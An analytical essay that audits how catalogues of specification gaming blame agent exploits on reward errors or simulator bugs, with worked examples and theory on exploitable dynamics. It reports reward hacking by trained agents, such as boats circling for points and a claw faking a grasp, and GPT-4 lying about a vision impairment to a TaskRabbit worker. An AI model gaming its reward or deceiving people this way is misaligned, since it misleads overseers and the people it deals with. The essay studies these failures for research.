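*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) describes an experiment in which the causes are certain, because the researchers planted the faults themselves. In a simulated data centre, they made a temperature sensor read 5°C too high. In a game called Treasure Grid, they added a step penalty that made hovering near small treasures more rewarding than crossing the grid. They wanted to know whether explanations of an agent's behaviour help people fix the fault. Researchers could also show the same agents to engineers, ask which part was faulty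 and count the wrong answers. They would need to check the paper's labels first, because it describes one planted fault as a bug in the "environment constants" even though the fault changes the reward, cutting it from 10 to 1.5 for a large treasure.

*Incident-Arena* (2026), a test of AI agents' reliability, reports how much four automated judges agreed about reward hacking. All four scored 2,272 of the 3,000 runs. They agreed more on how suspicious the runs were relative to each other than on which label to apply, and the paper warns that agreement is not evidence of accuracy. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines parts of eleven public datasets into a test for methods that detect reward hacking. It counts "environment exploitation" as one form of reward hacking, so an engineer can't tell from the general label whether to repair the simulator or the reward.

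*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* suggests that digital evolution probably surprises people most often through a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected. This is the impression of experienced researchers rather than a count, and it concerns how often rewards are wrong, not how often explanations are.

### How three catalogues sort their cases

The 2018 collection contains 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions. Two of its four groups roughly match the distinction between reward errors and simulator errors. "Misspecified fitness functions" covers scores that rewarded the wrong thing, and "unintended debugging" covers bugs in software or hardware. The collection correctly splits Sims's creatures between these two groups, with the falling towers in the first and the twitching swimmers in the second.

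The editors' decision to put the carbon search under misspecified fitness is more doubtful, because low energy was the right goal and the physicists repaired their energy model. Their decision is still reasonable to defend, since the energy model also supplied the fitness score and a single error corrupted both the model and the score. But a reader who saw only the heading might try to change the goal instead of the energy model.

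DeepMind's list does not sort cases by cause. A copy from April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries in one table, with columns for the description, researchers and sources but not the cause. By a rough count, a quarter of the descriptions mention a bug or error in a simulator, game, emulator or learned model. One entry on Montezuma's Revenge attributes a reappearing key to an emulator fault, but adds that it may be an intentional feature of the game. An entry on the simulated runner Half-Cheetah mixes two causes, describing an agent that exploits a reward for forward speed and causes a numerical overflow.

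The list includes both causes because Krakovna and colleagues define the task specification to include the training environment as well as the reward, so they count simulator bugs as one class of specification gaming. They argue that the deeper problem is a designer's false assumption. The designer of a real traffic system could likewise wrongly assume that its software has no security holes. This is a good reason to study the cases together, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to repair.

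Dharna and colleagues again divide the anecdotes, placing six under flawed objectives and six under "environmental weaknesses". The second group is broader than the 2018 group on debugging.

### An audit of 16 cases

The sample consists of all six anecdotes under "unintended debugging" in the 2018 collection, all six under environmental weaknesses in Dharna and colleagues' collection, and the four examples of gaming by trained agents in Krakovna and colleagues' article. Including every case in these groups prevents picking cases to suit an argument, but it means the sample includes some that few people retell, such as the StarCraft hand-over.

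For each case, the test compares the cause given in that text with the result of a cross-evaluation or, if nobody has run one, with the mechanism described in the best available account. Only the choice between simulator and reward matters, so Krakovna and colleagues' mistake about a shaping reward in CoastRunners doesn't count against them, because the fault was in the reward either way.

"Partly" means the stated cause explains only some of the behaviour, the exploit also needed another fault, or the answer depends on what the designers wanted. "No" means the account does not describe an exploited fault of the kind named. Confidence is lower where a rerun or a look at the code could easily change the verdict. The year shows which text is meant.

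| Text | Case | Cause given | What the evidence supports | Supported? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Virtual creatures (Sims, Cheney) | Simulator bugs | Errors in time steps and collisions | Yes | High |
| 2018 | Tic-tac-toe crash | Software bug | A bug in the opponents; any fault depends on the aim | Partly | Medium |
| 2018 | Aircraft brakes | Simulator overflow | A huge force recorded as zero | Yes | High |
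| 2018 | Robots that walked up walls | Game-engine bug | Walls failed to block the robots | Yes | Medium |
| 2018 | Q*bert | Game bugs | Behaviour of the real Atari program; a fault only for some targets | Partly | High |
| 2018 | Disabled robot arms | Bugs | No reported bug that helped either arm | No | Medium |
| 2020 | Lego stacking | Reward | Flipping the block earned the reward | Yes | High |
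| 2020 | CoastRunners | Reward | Circling outscored racing | Yes | High |
| 2020 | Hand that blocked the camera | Human feedback | People misjudged the image | Yes | High |
| 2020 | Walker with hooked legs | Simulator bug | Legs that passed into each other | Yes | Low |
| 2026 | Hide-and-seek | Physics bugs | True of the ramp, doubtful for the rest | Partly | Medium |
| 2026 | Footless humanoid | Physics bugs | Removal of a termination rule | No | Medium |
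| 2026 | Doom in a learned model | Model errors | Fireballs that vanished only in the model | Yes | High |
| 2026 | StarCraft hand-over | Environment | An exploit that needed two faults | Partly | Medium |
| 2026 | Evolved radio | Environment | Real physics and a faulty score | No | Medium |
| 2026 | GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA | Environment | No simulator and no training reward | No | High |

The evidence supports the stated cause in eight cases, supports it partly in four and doesn't support it in four.

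Two of the well-supported cases have not come up before. In the Lego task, a simulated robot arm was supposed to put a red block on top of a blue one, and the program rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead, which a real arm could also do. In NERO, a video game in which robots evolve while people play, players put up walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles, but the robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk up and over the walls. The developers traced this to a little-known bug in the Torque game engine, and the robots went around the walls once they fixed it.

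### A program that crashed its opponents

In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's AI class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One entry, an evolved neural network, encoded its moves with an exponential function, so it could choose very distant squares. An input of 14, for example, becomes about 1.2 million. The network evolved to open with such a move, which won many games because the other programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match.

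Suppose an opponent stores every square of its board at one byte each. A board with a million squares on each side would need a trillion bytes, far more memory than an ordinary computer had in 1997. A program that stored only the occupied squares would have needed space for just one more square.

The network did exploit a bug, as the 2018 collection reports, but the bug was in the opponents' code. The network had to beat those same opponents in the tournament, so their crashes were part of the target setting. If the student wanted to win the tournament, neither the dynamics nor the reward was wrong. But if the student wanted a network that played well, the reward was misspecified, because it gave a win by forfeit the same credit as five in a row.

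*Specification Gaming Examples* calls the distant moves "invalid", but an infinite board should allow a move on any empty square. If the tournament rules did forbid distant moves, the diagnosis would change, because the program running the matches should have rejected them. Its failure to do so would be an error in the dynamics.

### A walker that hooked its legs together

The walking figure comes from *AI Learns to Walk*, a 2019 video by a programmer known as Code Bullet. Krakovna and colleagues write that the figure learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground, and they use it as their main example of a simulator bug. *Specification Gaming Examples* attributes the sliding to a quirk in Box2D, a two-dimensional physics engine, and says that one leg clipped into the other and produced "phantom forces".

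These descriptions suggest different causes. Real legs can hook around each other, and a body with hooked legs might still shuffle along by pushing against the ground. If the score counted only distance, that would be a reward error. Overlapping legs point to a simulator error, because real legs can't occupy the same space. Even then, the forces between the legs should cancel, as they should have when Sims's creatures hit themselves, so those forces alone could not drive the body forward.

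An engineer could settle the question by recording the figure's horizontal momentum and the horizontal force from the ground. In correct physics, with no other outside forces,

change in momentum = average force from the ground × time.

If the figure gains 10 units of momentum while the ground supplies only 4, the physics engine has created the other 6. Neither description includes such a measurement, but a simulator bug is still the more likely explanation because "phantom forces" is hard to read any other way.

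### Arms that overcame a fault

The 2018 anecdote about disabled arms combines two experiments. Ecarlat and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to find many ways for a robot arm to move a small box around a table. They then disabled the gripper to stop it opening or closing. The algorithm found a way to hit the box that forced the fingers apart and left the box wedged between them. A real gripper might give way too, so the more likely problem is that the researchers had disabled the simulated gripper less thoroughly than they thought.

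In the other experiment, Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved networks to move a simulated arm, OSCAR-6, to a target. A change to the simulator accidentally disabled the arm's main motor, and evolution then took five times as long. The arm still reached its targets by moving its elbow slowly away and then whipping it back, which turned the whole robot. A person on a swivel chair can turn in a similar way, because friction holds the chair still during the slow movement but not during the fast one.

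The arm's strange movement revealed a bug in the simulator, but the bug made the task harder, so the arm gained nothing from it. Finding a bug after an agent behaves oddly is therefore not enough to show dynamics exploitation. The engineer also has to check that the agent's score falls when the bug is fixed, and this arm would presumably have done better with a working motor.

### The six environmental weaknesses

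Only the Doom case in this group clearly involves wrong dynamics. Dharna and colleagues call running away in hide-and-seek a "bug", but a missing boundary is not a mistake in the physics. They also describe the StarCraft hand-over as the agents breaking the simulator after the designers had patched the shield exploit. In Jakob Foerster's account, the program handed over control as it was written to do. He also places this in the first experiments without extra rewards for damage, so it probably didn't result from the patch.

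#### The humanoid that did not use its feet

The humanoid that slid along on its hips came from a search by Batra and colleagues for as many different gaits as possible. They distinguished gaits by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground, and had assumed that no gait could keep both feet off the ground all the time. Runs usually end after a fall, which saves computing time and prevents a long spell of thrashing on the floor from obscuring a few good steps. The researchers removed this rule to see what else the algorithm would find.

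Dharna and colleagues later write that the humanoid and the hide-and-seek agents were "exploiting bugs in that human-authored code". But they describe no bug in their account of the humanoid, and the algorithm was meant to look for gaits with every level of foot contact, including zero. Their summary at the end of the group correctly describes the humanoid case as an unusual gait that appeared when the researchers removed a reset rule.

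The simulated physics might still have contributed to the movement. Batra and colleagues compare it to gliding, which could mean that the simulated floor had too little friction. A simple way to check would be to replay the gait with more friction.

The 2018 collection lists a similar result under a very different heading, "unexpected, yet valid, solutions". Cully and colleagues searched for a six-legged robot's fastest gait at every combination of foot contact, and they also thought it could not walk without any of its feet touching the ground. But the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Cully and colleagues were collecting gaits that might help a real robot with broken legs, so a way to walk without feet was potentially useful. Dharna and colleagues, however, mention the elbow-walking robot as an example of a similar exploit.

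#### A radio and a hired worker

The evolved radio, a physical circuit, is mainly a case of reward error. Dharna and colleagues themselves quote Bird and Layzell, who blame the fitness function. Some doubt remains because the circuit depended on signals from nearby computers. If the researchers wanted an oscillator that worked anywhere, their laboratory was an unrepresentative place to test it.

The GPT-4 episode doesn't fit either cause. The Alignment Research Center was testing whether OpenAI's language model could copy itself to new computers. It gave the model a budget and a human helper who carried out the model's commands online. When a website presented a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, the model hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve it. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

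Early news reports suggested that GPT-4 had planned all this by itself, but Dharna and colleagues point out that the researchers supplied the TaskRabbit account and suggested hiring a worker. The helper clicked the links and typed the messages, though the model did choose the lie.

Cross-evaluation does not apply here. The website and the worker were real, so there were no simulated dynamics that could differ from the target. The researchers were testing a trained model, and no reward from the test shaped its behaviour. The episode is evidence about deception and what a model can do with human help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) more aptly cites it as an early sign of situational awareness, which is a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances.

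### Broad definitions and false statements

A text can give a simulator bug a name that suggests a reward error without saying anything false. Readers can check whether the text is accurate by replacing the name with the text's own definition. When Krakovna and colleagues call the hooked legs "specification gaming", they mean that the agent satisfied a task specification that included a faulty simulator, which is true if the simulator was faulty.

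Ngo and colleagues do less well on this check. They call a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards fail to correspond to the designer's actual preferences, but then give "bugs in their training environments" as examples of subtle misspecifications. A bug can let an agent earn high reward even when the reward function matches the designer's preferences exactly. The designers of the aircraft brakes wanted low forces, and their simulator reported low forces when the forces weren't low.

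Ngo and colleagues could reply that a reward must be wrong if it gives full marks to a landing that tears the aircraft apart, since no designer prefers that outcome, but this would make every simulator error a reward error by definition. The term would then no longer help anyone choose between fixing the simulator and fixing the reward. Their main argument concerns feedback from people and doesn't depend on this example.

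Rudner and Toner (2021) merge the causes more thoroughly in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They tie specification to the objective function, the formula that training optimises, and set other meanings aside in an endnote. They say specification gaming can happen after a designer has chosen this formula. Their examples are the CoastRunners boat, the tic-tac-toe crash, the robots that wiggled up walls and the agents that surfed on boxes. They acknowledge that the last two exploited bugs in a simulation, but then say specification is difficult because designers have to write down a simplified proxy for what they want.

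This affects Rudner and Toner's advice that policymakers ask what objective a system has and what perverse behaviour could result from optimising it. Asking this about CoastRunners reveals the problem, but a policymaker could study the wall-climbing robots' objective at length without learning that the game engine had a bug. Rudner and Toner do say that people usually find such bugs well before deploying a system, and that the bugs matter less to senior decision-makers than slow, subtle failures such as recommendation systems that promote extremist content.

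In other disagreements, both sources are right about what happened and differ only in how they classify it. Pan and colleagues list running away in hide-and-seek as reward hacking and attribute it to the lack of a penalty for leaving the play area, while Dharna and colleagues count it as an environmental weakness.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* separates the causes in one troubleshooting table, with a row for reward hacking, another for simulator bugs, and others for faults in observations, actions, the ends of runs and evaluation. The table's warning sign for reward hacking is a reward that rises while the real measure of success does not, and its warning sign for a simulator bug is impossible behaviour.

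### How far the counts depend on the rules

The number of misattributions among the 16 cases depends on how strictly they are judged, so the four unsupported verdicts don't establish a misattribution rate of 25%. A stricter reader could add the four partly supported cases, since each text gives an incomplete cause, for a total of eight. A more generous reader could accept each text's own categories. "Environmental weakness" might then cover the radio signals and the TaskRabbit worker, and "unintended debugging" might cover a bug that an arm revealed without exploiting. That would leave one clear error, the statement that the footless humanoid exploited bugs.

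The direction of the errors is no more reliable. In all four unsupported cases, the cause given in the text is the environment or a bug. But 12 of the 16 cases come from groups with that theme, so the sample had little chance of including a simulator error blamed on the reward. The carbon search, which the selection rule left out, may be such a case.

The texts are not independent either. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped write both the 2018 and 2026 collections, and Victoria Krakovna helped write the 2020 article and the 2026 collection. DeepMind's list credits the 2018 collection for many of its entries, so a mistake in one catalogue can easily pass into another. The editors also looked for surprising stories, so a simulated robot that shoots into the air is more likely to be included than one that walks slightly too fast.

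## Whether better objectives alone would prevent the behaviour

A reader who knows gaming mainly from the CoastRunners boat could reasonably conclude that designers need better objectives. The strong form of this claim is that the right reward would end gaming altogether, and the weaker form is that it would end most gaming and leave only a few simulator bugs to fix.

Whether the strong claim is true depends on what "the right reward" means. If it means a reward that matches what the designers want, the glitch launch in the first worked example shows that the claim is false, because launching earns more reward than walking in the faulty simulator even when the coded reward is exactly the intended one.

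The phrase can also mean any reward that leads the agent to learn the desired behaviour, whatever errors the simulator contains. Such a reward always exists. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Jan Leike and colleagues that some reward function can make any desired behaviour optimal. One simple way to build such a reward is to pay the agent for copying:

reward = 1 if the action is the one the desired policy would choose in this state, and 0 otherwise.

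With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that always complies earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. No policy can earn more, even if the simulator miscalculates the results of the robot's actions, so the robot gains nothing by exploiting a glitch. But designers who could write this reward would already know what the robot should do in every state, and they wouldn't need to train it. The practical question is how much a better objective helps designers who don't know the right behaviour in advance.

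### What supporters of better objectives claim

Krakovna and colleagues come close to claiming that better objectives alone would prevent gaming. They write that if the specification is right, the agent's creativity produces a desirable solution, such as Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol to the surprise of Go experts. But their "specification" includes the training environment as well as the reward. They describe reward design as a necessary part of building agents that do what people intend, which doesn't imply that it is enough.

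Researchers who learn rewards from people make more modest claims. *Learning from human preferences* (Amodei, Christiano and Ray, 2017) calls removing the need for hand-written goal functions "one step" towards safe AI. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, about the same project, says that people can spot and correct undesired behaviour during training, and calls this a crucial part of any safety system.

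Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took another approach in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, work of this kind treats a written reward as a possibly imperfect observation of the designer's true objective. An agent that reasons this way has reason to doubt its reward.

Doubt about the reward does not protect an agent from simulator errors. Suppose the robot in the first worked example is unsure whether its designers want it to pass checkpoints or cover distance, so it rates each policy by the lower of its two simulator scores. (This rule is an illustration, not Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' method.) The robot rejects both kinds of circling, which score 0 for distance. But it still chooses the glitch launch, which scores 20 on both measures, compared with 10 for walking.

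None of these arguments establishes the weaker claim that better rewards would end most gaming. The best support for that claim is the impression recorded in the 2018 collection of anecdotes that wrong measures of success are probably the most common source of surprises in digital evolution.

### The claw that only appeared to grasp a ball

The robot hand that blocked the camera, often called the claw, came from the 2017 project behind *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robot movement without giving them the tasks' own reward functions. Non-experts watched pairs of short clips and chose the better clip in each pair. A second program, the reward predictor, learned from these choices to score behaviour, and the agent trained on its scores. People had to review only about 0.1% of the agent's behaviour,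 according to DeepMind (2017).

OpenAI reports that agents sometimes did better with human feedback than with the normal reward function, because the person shaped the reward better than the programmer had. This is direct evidence that learning from people can improve on a hand-written objective.

A common formula for training a reward predictor on comparisons is

probability that a person prefers clip A = 1 / (1 + e^(*R*_B − *R*_A)),

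where *R*_A and *R*_B are the total predicted rewards for the two clips. If people choose clip A 88% of the time, the predictor learns to score it about 2 points higher. If they choose each clip half the time, it learns to score both the same.

Suppose the judges see the hand from only one viewpoint, and from there a hand hovering in front of the ball looks just like a hand holding it. When they compare clips of the two, they will choose each half the time, so the predictor will score hovering and grasping equally. Hovering is much easier to learn, so the agent has no reason to learn to grasp.

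A real claw could also hover between the camera and the ball, so a more accurate simulator would not have helped. The reward was misspecified, even though it was learned rather than written by hand. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a learned reward can also be wrong because the predictor generalises poorly from the clips it was trained on, and that more feedback can correct an agent that exploits its errors. More comparisons from the same angle would not have corrected the claw, because evaluators still could not have told hovering from grasping. OpenAI's depth cues helped because they gave evaluators better information for each comparison.

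Human judgments can sometimes discourage an agent from exploiting a simulator error. A person who sees a robot shoot into the air will probably prefer the other clip, and the predictor will then give the movement a lower score, much as a hand-written penalty can compensate for bad physics. But this works only for errors that people can see. Someone watching Feldt's simulated aircraft come to a stop could not have seen that the program recorded an enormous cable force as zero.

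### Why a small error is enough to reverse a ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, published in May 2026, applies the same test to reward errors and simulator errors. Two rewards are hackable, and two sets of dynamics are exploitable, if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

A coded reward and the owner's values can rank two plans in opposite orders depending on how much each part of the task is worth. In another version of Skalse and colleagues' cleaning example, the coded reward gives 1 for each room, while the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2. These two rewards never rank a pair of cleaning plans in opposite orders. But if the kitchen is worth 3 to the owner, the coded reward is higher for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen alone (2 against 1), while the owner prefers the kitchen alone (3 against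 2.5).

The 2026 paper proves that two different sets of dynamics are always exploitable under four conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The agent's possible policies include at least one policy together with every slight variation in its action probabilities.
- Neither set of dynamics gives every policy the same value.
- The two sets of dynamics do not rank all the policies identically.

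The proof considers small changes to a policy's action probabilities. If some change raises the policy's value in the simulator and lowers it in reality, a small step in that direction gives a policy that is better in the simulator but worse in reality than the one given by a small step in the opposite direction. If no policy has such a change, the paper shows that every pair of policies must have the same ranking in the simulator as in reality, which the fourth condition rules out.

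Limiting the agent to good policies does not avoid the problem. The result still holds if the agent is limited to policies within a fixed margin of the best one, however small that margin is. It also holds if the agent is limited to policies that choose one action at least 99% of the time in every state.

The same theorem applies to rewards, so the claim that better objectives alone would prevent gaming is very demanding. When the theorem's conditions hold, a coded reward that is only nearly right ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues had already proved this. They suggest that learned rewards may be better used as aids to training than as specifications to optimise, though they note that their strict definition weakens this conclusion.

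The theorem shows only that a wrongly ranked pair exists. Training may never find it, and the difference in value may be too small to matter. The 2026 paper describes its basic definition as restrictive because it treats tiny and disastrous reversals alike.

The position is less clear if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward can then rank policies differently from the true reward without reversing the order of any two. The 2026 paper adds a small condition missing from their proof and finds no matching guarantee for dynamics. Its counterexample has three policies: one earns reward at every step, one never does, and one earns it in only one of two states. But every possible set of dynamics ranks these policies in the same order, so a simulator error could not mislead an agent choosing among them.

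### Turning a known exploit into a reward

Another result in the paper seems to support better objectives. Whenever two sets of dynamics are exploitable, somebody can construct a new reward that forms a hackable pair with the original. The construction starts with two policies that the simulator and reality rank in opposite orders, such as the glitch launch and walking. The new reward for each state and action is

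discounted visits by walking − discounted visits by the launch,

with both counts taken in the simulator. Here is an invented example with a discount factor of 0.9, so each policy's discounted visits add up to 10.

| State and action | Visits by walking | Visits by the launch | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, taking a step | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Pressing the floor at the glitch angle | 0 | 7 | −7 |
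| Upright, standing still | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Under the new reward, walking earns 8 × 6 + 2 × 1 = 50 and the launch earns 2 × 6 − 7 × 7 + 1 × 1 = −36. The difference is 86, which equals 6² + 7² + 1². This difference is always a sum of squares, so the new reward always ranks walking above the launch in the faulty simulator, where the original reward ranks the launch higher.

Designers can write this reward only after they have found the launch and learned that walking does better in reality. A supporter of better objectives might conclude that a suitable reward exists for every simulator bug, but even if one does, designers cannot use this construction to prevent exploits they have not found.

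The new reward also doesn't make walking the best policy overall. A robot that only takes steps, even on the spot, earns 10 × 6 = 60, which is more than it would earn by walking. If an undiscovered glitch also involved ordinary steps, the new reward could encourage the robot to exploit it.

The construction does not work in the other direction, because some reward errors have no equivalent error in the dynamics. For example, a machine might have a red button and a blue one. One reward gives 1 for each press of red, and the other gives 1 for each press of blue. With a discount factor of 0.9, always pressing red scores 10 under the first reward and 0 under the second, and always pressing blue does the reverse. The rewards are therefore hackable. But what the machine does after each press does not affect either policy's score, so no error in the dynamics could reverse the policies' order.

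This asymmetry shows that anyone can restate a known dynamics exploit as a disagreement between rewards. Restating the exploit doesn't fix the simulated floor, so the asymmetry doesn't necessarily mean that reward errors are more fundamental than simulator errors.

### How far ahead an agent can safely plan

The paper also gives a definition that ignores small reversals. It calls two sets of dynamics ε-exploitable if policy A outscores policy B by more than ε (epsilon) under one set, and B outscores A by more than ε under the other. Here ε is a tolerance, measured in units of reward.

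The size of the possible reversals depends on the simulator's error and on how far ahead the agent plans. The error, δ (delta), is the largest share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next states, taken over every state and action. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the dynamics are not ε-exploitable if the effective horizon is at most

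H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With an error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1,

H = ½ × [2 + √(0 + 4/0.01)] = ½ × (2 + 20) = 11.

The guarantee therefore extends to 11 steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. With a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ, so doubling a long horizon requires cutting the error to about a quarter of its size.

The paper proves that extending this limit requires further assumptions. In its example, an agent earns 1 at each step until it falls into a state it cannot leave, where it earns nothing. One action is safe, and the other carries a 1% risk of falling into that state at each step. The simulator swaps the two actions' risks, so an agent that relies on it chooses the risky one.

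| Effective horizon (steps) | Real value of the safe action | Real value of the risky action | Loss from trusting the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 51 | 51 | 34 | 17 |
| 101 | 101 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| 1,001 | 1,001 | 91 | 910 |

The loss equals the tolerance at 11 steps, but at 101 steps the agent loses half the available reward, even though the simulator is never wrong by more than one percentage point.

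A full run in the Doom experiment lasts 2,100 steps. Guaranteeing a tolerance of 1 over that horizon would require an error below about 1 in 4.4 million. The comparison is rough because Doom runs have a fixed limit, while the formula assumes discounting.

The guarantee offers very little protection against glitches in hand-written simulators. Suppose the simulated floor always throws the robot when a foot presses at a certain angle, and a real floor never does. The simulator then assigns all the probability to the wrong next state, so δ is 1 and the safe horizon with a tolerance of 1 is only 2 steps. Because δ measures only the worst error, it stays at 1 however rarely the foot lands at that angle and however accurate the rest of the simulator is. The formula suits a learned model with small errors everywhere, but engineers would find it hard to confirm that the errors are small in situations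 they have not recorded.

Designers can also stay within the safe horizon by lowering the discount factor. This changes the agent's objective and reduces exploitation without correcting the simulator, so it partly supports the claim that better objectives alone would prevent the behaviour. But the agent then gives little weight to later consequences that the designers may care about, such as a fall a hundred steps later.

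### Simulator bugs as false assumptions

Krakovna and colleagues make a good case against treating simulator bugs as a separate problem. They describe such a bug as a symptom of a "failure of abstraction", meaning that the designer's simplified picture of the task is wrong in a way the agent can exploit. Their example of insecure traffic software involves the same kind of mistake without a simulator. Designers rarely state the assumptions behind their picture of the task, usually because the details never occurred to them, and the risk grows as tasks become too complex for anyone to consider everything. On this view, better specification would address errors in both the reward and the simulator.

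This account of how designers go wrong is convincing, but it does not support the claim that better objectives *alone* would prevent gaming, because under this account, improving the specification includes correcting the simulator's physics.

The traffic system and the faulty simulator also need different repairs. A security hole in a real traffic network is part of the target setting, so an agent that exploits it in training can keep exploiting it after training. A more accurate simulator would reproduce the hole and might help the agent find it sooner. The traffic designers would have to close the hole or give the agent an objective that rules out using it. But a more accurate simulator would remove the glitch launch, because a real floor doesn't throw the robot.

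### An agent that doubts its simulator

Krakovna and colleagues also ask whether designers could build agents that correct false assumptions instead of gaming them. If an agent's objective were to move the real robot along the course, and it treated the simulator as possibly wrong, it would have no reason to use a movement that works only in simulation.

The agent's choice then depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to the real floor behaving like the simulated one. Walking covers a distance worth 10 in either case. The launch is worth 20 if the simulator is right and 0 if it is wrong, so its expected value is 20*p*. The agent should therefore launch only if *p* is greater than 0.5.

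| Agent's objective | Its belief that the simulated floor is right | Value of the launch | Value of walking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in the simulator | 20% | 20 | 10 | Launch |
| Distance in reality | 100% | 20 | 10 | Launch |
| Distance in reality | 20% | 4 | 10 | Walk |

A better objective doesn't stop the exploit if the agent still fully trusts the simulator. Doubting the simulator isn't enough either if the agent is optimizing only its simulated score. The exploit stops when both the objective and the belief change, so a team that credited the improvement to a better objective would be overlooking the change in what the agent believes about the simulator.

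The agent also needs a reason to adopt the new belief. If it has only encountered the simulated floor, it has no evidence that real floors behave differently. Its designers could give it information about the dynamics, either by providing recordings from a real robot or by telling it to distrust movements that involve unusually large forces.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes several methods for planning with an uncertain model. Robust methods consider a range of possible dynamics and choose the policy with the best worst-case result. MOReL (2020) adds inescapable states wherever the model is very uncertain. Both would discourage the glitch launch if the designers had identified the floor as a source of uncertainty. They could also discourage an unusual movement that works.

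Other methods, including E³ and R-Max, send the agent towards uncertain situations to learn about them. On a real robot, such an agent would try the launch, find that the floor doesn't throw it, and correct its model. In the faulty simulator, the same experiment would appear to confirm that launching works. An agent that doubts its simulator therefore needs some real-world experience to check whether its doubts are justified.

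### The evolved radio and the case for accurate dynamics

The opposite claim is that agents would stop gaming if their dynamics were accurate. The evolved radio is a good test because real physics determined how every circuit behaved. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe a board that held ten transistors, connected by programmable switches. For each candidate circuit, a computer set the switches, waited 5 milliseconds and took 20 readings over the next 2 milliseconds. The fitness was

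*a* + *k* × (*f*_min/*f*_max) × (*f*_target − |*f*_target − *f*|),

where *a* is the average strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency, and *f*_min and *f*_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among the 20 readings. The target was 25 kilohertz. The fraction rewards a steady frequency, because it equals 1 when all the readings agree. If the average frequency was 60 hertz or less, the circuit earned only *a*.

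The researchers had foreseen that circuits could earn frequency points from the 50-hertz hum of the British mains supply, so they added the 60-hertz limit to the score to exclude it. The limit did not exclude the radio signals from nearby computers.

In early trials, the researchers had rewarded only genuine oscillation, but a random network of transistors is extremely unlikely to produce it, so they added the credit for strength.

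The final experiment produced ten genuine oscillators in 20 runs. All ten were within 1% of the target frequency and had an output of at least 100 millivolts. The high-scoring circuits that did not oscillate steadily, including the apparent radio receivers, had outputs of about 10 to 50 millivolts.

An invented comparison shows how close the scores could be. Bird and Layzell set *k* so that the target frequency corresponded to 3 volts. If *a* is also in volts, a 100-millivolt oscillator that holds exactly 25 kilohertz scores 3.1. Suppose a radio receiver has an output of 50 millivolts, and its readings range from 24 to 25 kilohertz with an average of 24.5. It scores

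0.05 + 3 × (24/25) × (24.5/25) = 2.87,

or 93% of the oscillator's score, although it generates no signal of its own.

Accurate dynamics did not prevent this exploit. A cruder test might have, because no circuit could have become a receiver in a simulation without radio waves. Bird and Layzell argue that simulations cannot, in practice, produce new kinds of sensor, because programmers include only the influences they consider relevant. They therefore treat the radio as a valuable discovery, even though they had asked for an oscillator.

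Real settings can also give an agent access to its reward. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent in an isolated simulator cannot change its task specification, but that outside the simulator every specification has a physical form, such as code on a computer or preferences in someone's head. A traffic system, for example, could raise its score by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach. Skalse and colleagues reply that a reward could in principle forbid all such tampering, provided the recorded state captures its effects. That would improve the objective, and a more physically accurate simulator would not be a substitute.

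Bird and Layzell also describe circuits that, unlike the radio, were genuine oscillators. Some of them stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Reloading such a circuit made it work again, with the iron on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in their original order. When the researchers replaced one typical circuit's transistors with supposedly identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30%. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because they used it as a path to ground.

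The score correctly rewarded the oscillators while they were oscillating. They failed because conditions had changed. Even tests on real hardware can therefore have the wrong dynamics if the designers want a circuit to work elsewhere. To evolve a portable oscillator, an engineer would have to test each candidate in several rooms and with several sets of transistors.
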